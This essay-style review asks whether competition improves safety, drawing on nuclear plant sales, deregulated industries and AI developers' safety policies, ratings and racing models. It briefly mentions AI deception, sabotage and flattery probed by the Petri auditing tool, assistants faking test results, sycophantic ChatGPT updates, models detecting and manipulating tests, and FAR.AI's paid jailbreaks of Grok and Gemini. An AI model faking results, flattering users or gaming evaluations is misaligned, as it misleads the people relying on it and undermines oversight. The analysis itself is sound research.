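Because only about half the reactors changed hands, researchers could compare them with the rest in the same years and under the same federal safety rules. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference-in-differences:

**effect of sale = change at sold reactors − change at unsold reactors**

Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others. The estimated effect would be −0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2, or 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. This assumption is more believable here than in many studies because the sales followed state electricity policy rather than each reactor's safety record. Hausman also controlled for differences such as the reactors' size and technology.

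Hausman looked at four kinds of evidence:

- **Initiating events:** unplanned emergency shutdowns, which indicate that something has gone wrong.
- **Fires** at the plant.
- **Escalated enforcement:** the regulator's actions over more serious violations.
- **Radiation exposure** among workers.

All four measures fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates were imprecise because most of these events are rare. The sold reactors were also running more, which gave them more opportunities for accidents. The drop in emergency shutdowns is the weakest evidence of improved safety, because an owner paid for output has a financial reason to avoid shutdowns anyway. The drops in fires and radiation exposure are stronger evidence.

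Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the result for initiating events. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and method, they found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008, the effect could easily have been due to chance. A benefit that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that better incentives made reactors safer. Hausman (2019) responded in the same journal with *Comment*.

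The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse. Davis and Wolfram's separate estimate also showed fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. That drop could have been due to chance, but their data were precise enough to show that an increase of more than 5% was unlikely. The most cautious conclusion is that the sold reactors produced more electricity with no measured loss of safety.

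None of these studies could measure the most important risk, a meltdown. Hausman assumed that smaller problems become more common as the risk of disaster rises. She also warned that limited liability would protect owners from much of the cost of a catastrophe. Even the cost of smaller problems to owners depends on whether a regulator can close an unsafe plant. An owner about to close a reactor for good would have less reason to repair it, because there would be few future sales to protect.

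Electricity trading may also have created a danger outside plant owners' control. A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel after it shuts down, and normally gets it from the grid. Tsai's *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety* examines grid faults that shut down American reactors or cut off their outside power between 1990 and 2011. These faults became more likely where regional markets took over. Tsai attributed this to electricity travelling further and in larger amounts than the grid's designers had expected, rather than to neglected equipment.

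The American experience may not apply elsewhere. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) found that the effect of similar reforms on reactor reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada. Besides market prices, American reactors had help from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry-funded body that monitors plants and gives them strong incentives to reduce risk. Wolak and Taylor credit it with part of the industry's success. An accident at one plant can lead to costly new rules for all plants, so owners have a reason to watch each other.

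### Staff cuts and the transition

The Wisconsin researchers wrote their review, NUREG/CR-6735, while many of these sales were under way. They looked for warnings in three industries that had already changed: American airlines, American railroads and Britain's privatised nuclear plants. They relied on published studies and interviews and deliberately searched for problems, so their review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

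All three industries kept a reasonable safety record overall, and the government left safety rules in force in each. Each also had some help that another industry might lack.

| Industry | What helped | What caused concern |
|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Decades of improving technology | New airlines, mergers and too few government inspectors |
| US railroads | Higher profits and a more active safety regulator | Staff cuts, fatigue and badly managed mergers |
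| British nuclear plants | Large subsidies and a regulator that prepared early | Staff cuts, heavy use of contractors and lost expertise |

Competition gave companies a reason to prevent breakdowns, but also to cut staff. Employment at the largest American freight railroads fell by 62% between 1976 and 1996. Accidents fell too, so many of those jobs were probably not essential to safety. But safety improved more slowly after the mid-1980s, and human error became the leading cause of train accidents.

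After Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific in 1996, the combined railroad had three fatal accidents within seven months, which killed seven employees. The Federal Railroad Administration blamed too few staff, fatigue, weak supervision and poor dispatching. Supervisors had too little time for safety because they were doing the paperwork of clerks who had lost their jobs. The agency's administrator said there had been no apparent warning.

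The danger is greatest during the changes, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review. Managers have to do more with fewer people, and staff may not know who is responsible for what. In Britain, companies sometimes laid off workers before the expected drop in workload. The effects of a cut can take a long time to appear, so a company may keep cutting after it has gone too far.

Regulators responded by examining companies' plans before they took effect. American rail regulators proposed that merging railroads submit a safety plan for approval, and Britain's nuclear inspectors made plants assess the risks of staff cuts in advance. The British inspectorate had also hired more people to prepare for privatisation, while the FAA had lost about a fifth of its inspectors in the years after airline deregulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff also fell, from more than 3,300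 in 1993 to about 2,800 in 2000, just as utilities began selling their reactors.

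## Whether AI companies compete on safety

AI companies have copied one another's safety policies, and several have made their models better behaved while racing to release them. Crash-test ratings improved cars because customers chose the safer ones, but there is little evidence that customers choose the safer AI company. Since 2025, leading developers have made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do.

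### How safety policies spread

One of Anthropic's company values, listed in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, is to start a "race to the top" in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". Anthropic also says "the market agrees" that building reliable and secure systems is a collective responsibility, but customers could agree and still not pay more for a safer model.

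Anthropic's main attempt to start such a race was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy described abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards the company would then need. Anthropic (2026) counts influence on rivals as one of the policy's successes, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took about eight months and Meta took 17. METR, the research group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counts twelve developers with published ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But four of the nine leading companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still had none in June 2026: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

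The spread of these policies doesn't show that companies were competing for customers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to write such policies, so some may have been keeping that promise rather than responding to Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI now has a second document that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. As with seat belts and airbags, a few companies acted before the law required it, and the law may now do more than competition to get the rest to adopt such policies.

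The policy also changed Anthropic's products. To meet its own rules on chemical and biological weapons, the company built classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It activated these classifiers in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. Some other companies have added similar filters for biological weapons. The filters protect outsiders from misuse, and most customers gain nothing directly from them, so extra sales can't easily explain why companies added them. Companies seem willing to protect outsiders when it is fairly cheap. But Anthropic doubts that one company could afford the safeguards that later models will need, and it cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

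### Better-behaved models

Competition might also improve safety by rewarding companies that can control their models. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. His main example is Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery from another in long, realistic conversations, and a third model scores the results. Misbehaviour scores fell sharply over 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though Rinehart describes xAI as an exception.

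Rinehart's argument concerns developers' tools and doesn't mention customers, but customer demand could strengthen it. A business that pays for a coding assistant wants it to follow instructions and report honestly whether the code works. An assistant that fakes test results is a bad product and a warning about what a more capable model might do. Fixing it to satisfy customers could also improve safety, much as nuclear plant owners reduced emergency shutdowns because a reactor earns nothing while it is idle.

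The drop in Petri scores is still weak evidence that competition makes AI safer, because it shows only that measured behaviour improved while companies were competing. xAI faced the same competition without similar progress. Developers are also optimising for the test. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed having a metric to "hill-climb on", meaning to improve step by step. Carmakers similarly strengthened the driver's side of their cars, which IIHS tested, and left the passenger side weaker until IIHS tested that too. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which cars cannot do. Rinehart himself accepts that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

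Customers also demand fixes only for faults that they notice and dislike. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But a user who wants harmful help, such as a hacker, has no reason to complain when a model provides it. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index said that alignment was arguably "working 'too well'" in cases involving suicide and cyberattacks, because the models had gone along with their users.

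Customers are even less likely to notice how a company tests its models before release. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the models it assessed. These trials measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial related to biological risk, but says that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. An AI company that waited for a long trial would fall behind rivals that didn't, whereas carmakers can fit safety work into their regular redesigns.

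### What buyers have rewarded

There is little evidence on whether people will pay for safer AI. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes the most striking episode, which followed a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. In the following days, Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts.

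Some of those users may have been rewarding safety, since limits on surveillance protect the public and a person might reasonably trust a company more for refusing a powerful customer. But others probably wanted to support a company that had defied the Trump administration, or had just seen Anthropic in the news. At about the same time as the dispute, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development. If people had downloaded the app because they thought Anthropic was doing more to prevent an AI catastrophe, that decision should have put some of them off, though most had probably never heard of the pledge.

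A place in the charts is also weak evidence of spending, because the app is free to download and the ranking doesn't show how many people subscribed or kept using it. Duong and Scott could isolate the effect of a crash-test award because the criteria changed while the cars stayed much the same. A similar study of AI would need to track subscriptions when a company's safety rating changed but its models and prices did not.

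The Defense Department was also a large customer, and it preferred fewer limits and punished Anthropic for its restrictions. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, although critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses.

The seller may not know how a customer uses its model. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. An ordinary customer who chose Claude because of those limits would have been even less able to check whether they were followed.

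### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

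The first version of Anthropic's policy already had an escape clause, but according to GovAI it allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The clause in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

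The 2026 policy reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards and reserve the right to relax them if rivals were careless. It now begins with more modest commitments and promises to do more in certain cases:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead:** If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control.
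- **Every close competitor is careful:** If they can all make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard:** If Anthropic could add it at a similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

The last commitment is a written promise to take part in a race to the top. But none of the three commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when a company has the most to lose by delaying. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

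Competition was only one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. The company also found its danger thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic also blamed slow government action and an anti-regulatory political climate. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

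Google DeepMind also takes competitors' safeguards into account. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some protections would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider what is already available elsewhere. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are as capable and have few safeguards.

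That reasoning can be right for each company and still leave everyone less safe. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and neither blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. If only one adds a filter, the attacker uses the other's model, so the filter prevents very little. The attacker has to find another way only if both add one. But each company can correctly say that its own filter would achieve little alone, so neither adds one. Google DeepMind has not used this reasoning to lower all its standards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the policy, says the same update tightened security against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.

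The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat in 2026 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That retreat may encourage other companies to weaken their policies, but it did not start the trend. OpenAI had adopted its clause about competitors ten months earlier, and Google DeepMind (2025) had already described the security of AI systems as a collective-action problem.

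Weaker promises also don't always mean weaker safeguards. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced new safety measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and it had recently experienced a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some of its frontier training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs.

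OpenAI slowed down despite a close race. But it did so after a breach, when the danger was easy to see and another incident could have been very expensive. Its decision is therefore weak evidence that companies would pause over a danger that had not yet caused visible harm.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both want a slowdown or pause to be possible, and the head of Google DeepMind would back one too. All of them want other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms outsiders can verify, and none has promised to stop first.

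### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index is the closest thing AI companies have to a crash-test rating. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions since 2024. Its president, Max Tegmark, has criticised AI companies for resisting regulation, so the Institute is not a neutral observer. It tries to limit the effect of its views by having outside experts assign the grades.

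For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. They used company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Five of the nine companies replied. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies in six areas:

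- **Risk assessment:** how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the results.
- **Current harms:** how models score on safety benchmarks, as well as privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** the quality of its published policy on severe risks.
- **Existential safety:** its plans and research for controlling far more capable AI.
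- **Governance and accountability:** whether its legal structure favours safety, and whether employees can report problems.
- **Information sharing:** how openly it describes its models and risks, and how it deals with governments.

Reviewers graded only the areas they knew well and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Institute converted their letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them in each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

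This method gives disclosure a lot of weight. A company that raised its information-sharing grade from a D to a B would gain a third of a point overall without changing its models, enough to lift xAI from an F to a D−. Openness helps outsiders find problems, but it doesn't by itself make a model less dangerous. The Institute also can't verify most of what companies tell it, and it doesn't grade how much they spend on protecting models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

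### Grades from 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in the first edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to a magazine article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The leading companies' grades had risen by December 2025 but then stalled. The winter scores below come from the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

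| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
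| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in 2026, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. A race to the top should have raised most scores. But the changes among the top scorers are too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped a grade because its score fell by 0.03, which took it below the 2.3 boundary. The Institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so part of the decline may reflect a stricter assessment.

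The drops in xAI's and DeepSeek's grades are harder to dismiss. xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also cited reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. But xAI already had an F for current harms in the winter, so its lower overall grade must come from other areas, such as governance, which fell from a D to an F.

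Meta's improvement came partly from policy and testing. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from a D+ to a C−, and its risk assessment grade also improved. But its grade for current harms fell from a D+ to a D−, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The winter grades for each area are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B− in the same period, even though it had dropped its pause pledge. The reviewers thought its policy was still the most detailed.

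It is hard to tell whether any company has lost customers because of low grades. After the Rover 100 got one star, buyers abandoned it and Rover stopped selling it. None of the Index's 37 indicators covers sales, so it doesn't show whether anything similar happened to xAI or DeepSeek. Buyers have also had little to choose from, since no company has scored above a C+.

### Testing the models themselves

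People choosing an AI product usually want to know about the model, and a company's grade is only indirect evidence of that. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. The Index does include several model-level benchmarks, such as Stanford University's HELM Safety, which tests for qualities such as fairness and resistance to harmful requests. Anthropic and OpenAI did best on these benchmarks overall, Alibaba Cloud did better than one reviewer expected, and Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the rest.

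*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test closer to a laboratory crash test. FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help reliably for under $300.

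These results only partly match the Index. Reviewers had given Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its model was far easier to misuse than theirs, which a buyer relying on that grade would have missed. Four models are too few to show how often the grades and test results disagree, but the test suggests that a company can have a respectable testing programme and still sell a poorly protected model.

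A good result on FAR.AI's test also gives customers less reason to switch than a good crash-test rating does. A five-star car protects its buyer in a crash, but subscribing to a well-protected model makes a customer no safer from a biological attack, because the attacker can use a less protected one. Businesses might still prefer the better-protected model to avoid legal trouble or damage to their reputations. Cost may not be the main obstacle for companies with weaker protections, since FAR.AI has drawn up a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use.

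Researchers have checked crash-test ratings against deaths and injuries on real roads, but the Index has no comparable check. Its reviewers noted that good benchmark scores could coexist with serious harm, citing a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, whose family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. One lawsuit can't show that the benchmarks are wrong, since the allegations may be false and a company with more users will probably face more claims. A fair comparison would need the number of harmful incidents per user for each model and information about who those users were.

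The Index's overall grades would also be a poor choice for such a study, because they already count serious incidents. Companies with more reported harm would tend to have lower grades even if the rest of the rating had no predictive value. Researchers would do better to compare a model's benchmark score from before its release with what happened afterwards. They could do this for fairly common harms, such as bad advice to people in distress. Biological attacks are too rare to study this way, so researchers would have to rely on smaller failures, as Hausman did with fires and emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants.

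## Economic models of competition and safety in AI

There is little evidence yet on whether customers reward safer AI companies, so economists have used models to work out when competition should make AI safer. They assume that a few companies each try to maximize profit, specify the choices open to each company, and calculate the outcome. These models can show the conditions under which competition would help or harm safety, though not how real companies behave. Four recent models reach different conclusions, mainly because their assumptions differ about who is harmed when AI fails and what a company gains by being first.

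### Businesses that use the same AI model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday mistakes by AI in a market where one company, the provider, sells access to its model to several businesses that compete for customers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves money, but if it gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine.

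The provider moves first, by deciding how much safety training to give its model. It then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally how much to sell. Its cost per sale is:

**c = a + b / n^β**

Here n is the number of training examples aimed at safety, b is the cost of the mistakes that training can prevent, and β is how quickly training prevents them. The term a covers everything else, including the cost of mistakes that no amount of training would prevent.

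Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and β = 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the most any customer would pay. With 100 examples, the cost is 0.2 + 0.1/10 = 0.210. With 400 examples, it is 0.2 + 0.1/20 = 0.205. Four times as much data halves the preventable part of the cost but lowers the total by only about 2%.

With two businesses and no fees, Tsoy's formula for profit becomes:

**profit = M × [(2 − s − 2 × own cost + s × rival's cost) / (4 − s²)]²**

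M is the size of the market. The substitutability, s, is 0 if customers would never switch between the two businesses and close to 1 if their products are nearly identical. The table sets M at $1 billion and shows what happens when a business goes from 100 examples to 400.

| Profit before paying for the training ($m) | No competition (s = 0) | Some competition (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither business invests | 156.0 each | 99.9 each |
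| Only one invests: the investor | 158.0 | 101.5 |
| Only one invests: its rival | 156.0 | 99.4 |
| Both invest | 158.0 each | 101.1 each |

A business that invests alone raises its profit by 1.3% without competition and by 1.7% with it. Under competition, it gains partly by taking sales from its rival, which loses about $0.4 million. But competition has already reduced both businesses' profits, so the gain in dollars is smaller, at $1.7 million instead of $2.0 million. A business has to weigh that gain against the cost of the training, so in this example competition makes it slightly less willing to invest.

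Tsoy's main result is that competing businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose the training costs $1.5 million and s = 0.5. Before subtracting that cost, each business gains about $1.7 million by investing, whatever its rival does, so both invest. But when both invest, each gains only about $1.3 million compared with neither investing. That doesn't cover the cost, so they would make more money by agreeing not to invest. This is a collective action problem like the one Askell and colleagues described, except that here it raises safety.

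Extra competitors don't raise safety further. As the number of businesses grows, each sells less and would pay for less safety training on its own.

The provider may invest too little for a different reason. Its training makes the model safer for every business, but its fees capture only part of the benefit. Suppose its subscription captures half. Suppose also that its data is less relevant than the businesses' own, so that 100 of its examples are worth 10 of theirs. As long as the businesses also do some training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit.

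Making the provider liable for accidents would not necessarily help. If the law simply moved existing liability from the businesses to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match and nobody would invest more. New liability would increase investment if training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it could reduce investment by making the whole business less profitable.

The competitors in this model are businesses that use AI, such as the travel agencies. When Tsoy considers several competing AI providers, fees fall but safety investment stays the same, as long as switching between providers is difficult. The model therefore gives little reason to think that competition between companies like OpenAI and Anthropic makes their models safer.

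Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk. The cost function describes small errors that cost the business money and become steadily rarer with more data. Tsoy further assumes that AI never gives one business enough of an advantage to drive out the others. These assumptions suit a travel agency's chatbot, but not a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Releasing early or waiting

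In Tsoy's model, safety training never delays a product, but in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the main decision is when to release. Two companies each have a new AI product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each can release its product or hold it back for testing. Release shows for certain whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product.

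A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. The first company may have used data from its users to improve its product, or those users may find switching a nuisance.

Suppose two companies can each release a product immediately or wait and test it first. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A company with the market to itself earns $100 million per period from a safe product, but an unsafe one costs it $450 million in damages. If only one company released immediately, it would lose an average of $10 million in the first period (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 450). If testing caught every fault, the two companies would maximize their combined earnings by both waiting.

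But each company is tempted to release first and keep a larger share of the market later. The larger share matters only if both products turn out to be safe, since otherwise the companies won't be sharing a market. If the chance that both are safe is 72%, a company that keeps 70% of the market instead of half gains an expected 0.72 × 0.2 × $100 million = $14.4 million, more than the $10 million it expects to lose.

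| Share the first company keeps | Value of being first ($m) | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3.6 | Both wait |
| 60% | 7.2 | Both wait or both release early |
| 70% | 14.4 | Both release early |

In the middle row, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If both release early, they split the first-period market, so each expects to lose $5 million, less than the $7.2 million advantage it would give up by waiting. If the other company waits, releasing alone isn't worth the expected loss of $10 million. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in such cases to fear of missing out, because both companies would be better off if they both waited.

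Competition can also cause delay. In practice, tests miss some faults, and AI companies build their products in similar ways, so one product's failure suggests that others may be unsafe too. A company may therefore wait and let its rival take the risk of releasing first. Choi and colleagues find that one or both companies may wait even when they would earn more in total if both released early and learned from the results. For a given first-mover advantage, as the products become more likely to be unsafe, the companies go from racing to waiting for each other, and then to a point where neither would release early even if they cooperated.

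Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would not fully solve the problem of early release. Choi and colleagues calculate the liability that would lead a single company to release at the best time for society. With the same liability, two competing companies may still release too early, because each also wants to be first.

All of this depends on companies being able to see a failure and reverse it, as OpenAI could with the ChatGPT update that flattered users. A company that could not withdraw an unsafe product would not benefit from finding the fault through early release. Rivals would learn nothing by waiting if the company could hide the failure.

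### Dividing resources between speed and safety

The other two models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work slows the firm down but lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe.

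If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. One plausible reason for the shift in spending is that a firm's safety work helps mostly if that firm wins the race, and each firm's chance of winning falls as rivals join.

When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The economists suggest this could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that slowed everyone would relieve the pressure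 to sacrifice safety. A firm could also slow its rivals by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when many firms are competing but increase it when few are.

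The result about the number of firms depends on holding the industry's total resources fixed. In practice, a new AI company often brings new investors, which changes both the number of firms and the money available. Other assumptions can reverse the result. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete through a risky activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. The danger arises only with at least two players, but adding players beyond two makes them less reckless.

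### A catastrophe that hits everyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe might not deter anyone from racing. Two players, such as the United States and China, decide when to deploy AGI. If it is safe, whoever deployed it first gets the whole prize. If it isn't, both suffer equally. The two payoffs are:

**deploying first = p × V − (1 − p) × D − I**

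**letting the rival deploy first = −(1 − p) × D**

V is the value of the prize, p is the chance that AGI is safe, D is the damage to each player from a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deployment. The expected damage, (1 − p) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The table uses invented values of V = 100, I = 10 and p = 50%.

| Damage from a catastrophe (D) | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying first |
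|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |
| 10,000 | −4,960 | −5,000 | 40 |

In the last two rows, deployment is a terrible bet, but each player still does better by going first. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect peace if its enemy also holds back. Waiting is therefore worth about 0, and a larger D makes the country less willing to attack.

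The difference comes from Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If both players could hold back, each would get 0, which is much better than −460. Tan defends the assumption by treating the race as already under way. Tan also acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a different result. In that model, players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can last if the risk is larger than the advantage of moving first.

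The damage also stops cancelling out if one player thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose it believes its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. With D at 1,000, deploying first is still worth −460, but letting the rival go first is now worth −600. The advantage of going first rises from 40 to 140 and keeps growing as D increases. The developers who worry most about catastrophe could then have the strongest reason to race, and Tan thinks the leaders of several AI companies already reason this way. Conversely, a developer that trusted its rival to be more careful would have a reason to let the rival go first.

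Tan suggests two ways to weaken the race. One is to share the prize. In the example, going first would bring no advantage if the second player received 40% of the prize. The other is to make developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that this penalty would have to be twice the damage each player would suffer to make a developer as cautious as society would want. Nobody could pay that much in the case of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help.

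### Whether rivals can stop together

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes a disaster that would hit both firms, but it lets each firm see and respond to what the other does. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk lasts until both have stopped.

Two firms won't race forever if each can immediately see the other stop, each knows the other is rational, and the risk of going further eventually outweighs the profit. Once it does, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. The firms may still go further than a single firm would.

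The limit can disappear if a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped. Each firm then has little reason to stop first, and both may continue until a catastrophe occurs. The same happens if each thinks its rival will probably never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race that risks a shared catastrophe is therefore unstoppable only when the firms can't observe or trust each other well enough.

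Whether firms race may also depend on how far their technology has already advanced. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if their technology is only slightly ahead of what is safe, but race if it is far ahead. This may be because a pause long enough for safety research to catch up would cost them too much profit.

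Estimates of how much danger a race adds depend heavily on the starting assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses forecasters' estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies race at full speed, and calculates that a common rule on speed would reduce it to 5.8%. If the starting figure is 25%, the same rule would reduce it to 3.8%. Coordination greatly reduces the risk in both cases, but the model can't be used to determine which starting figure is right.

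### What makes AI a market or a race

The models agree more than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different kinds of harm.

| Model | Who suffers from a failure | What being first brings |
|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | The business whose chatbot failed | Nothing |
| Choi and colleagues | The company, for part of the harm, and society | A larger share of the market |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone | The rewards of AGI |
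| Tan | Both players equally | The whole prize |

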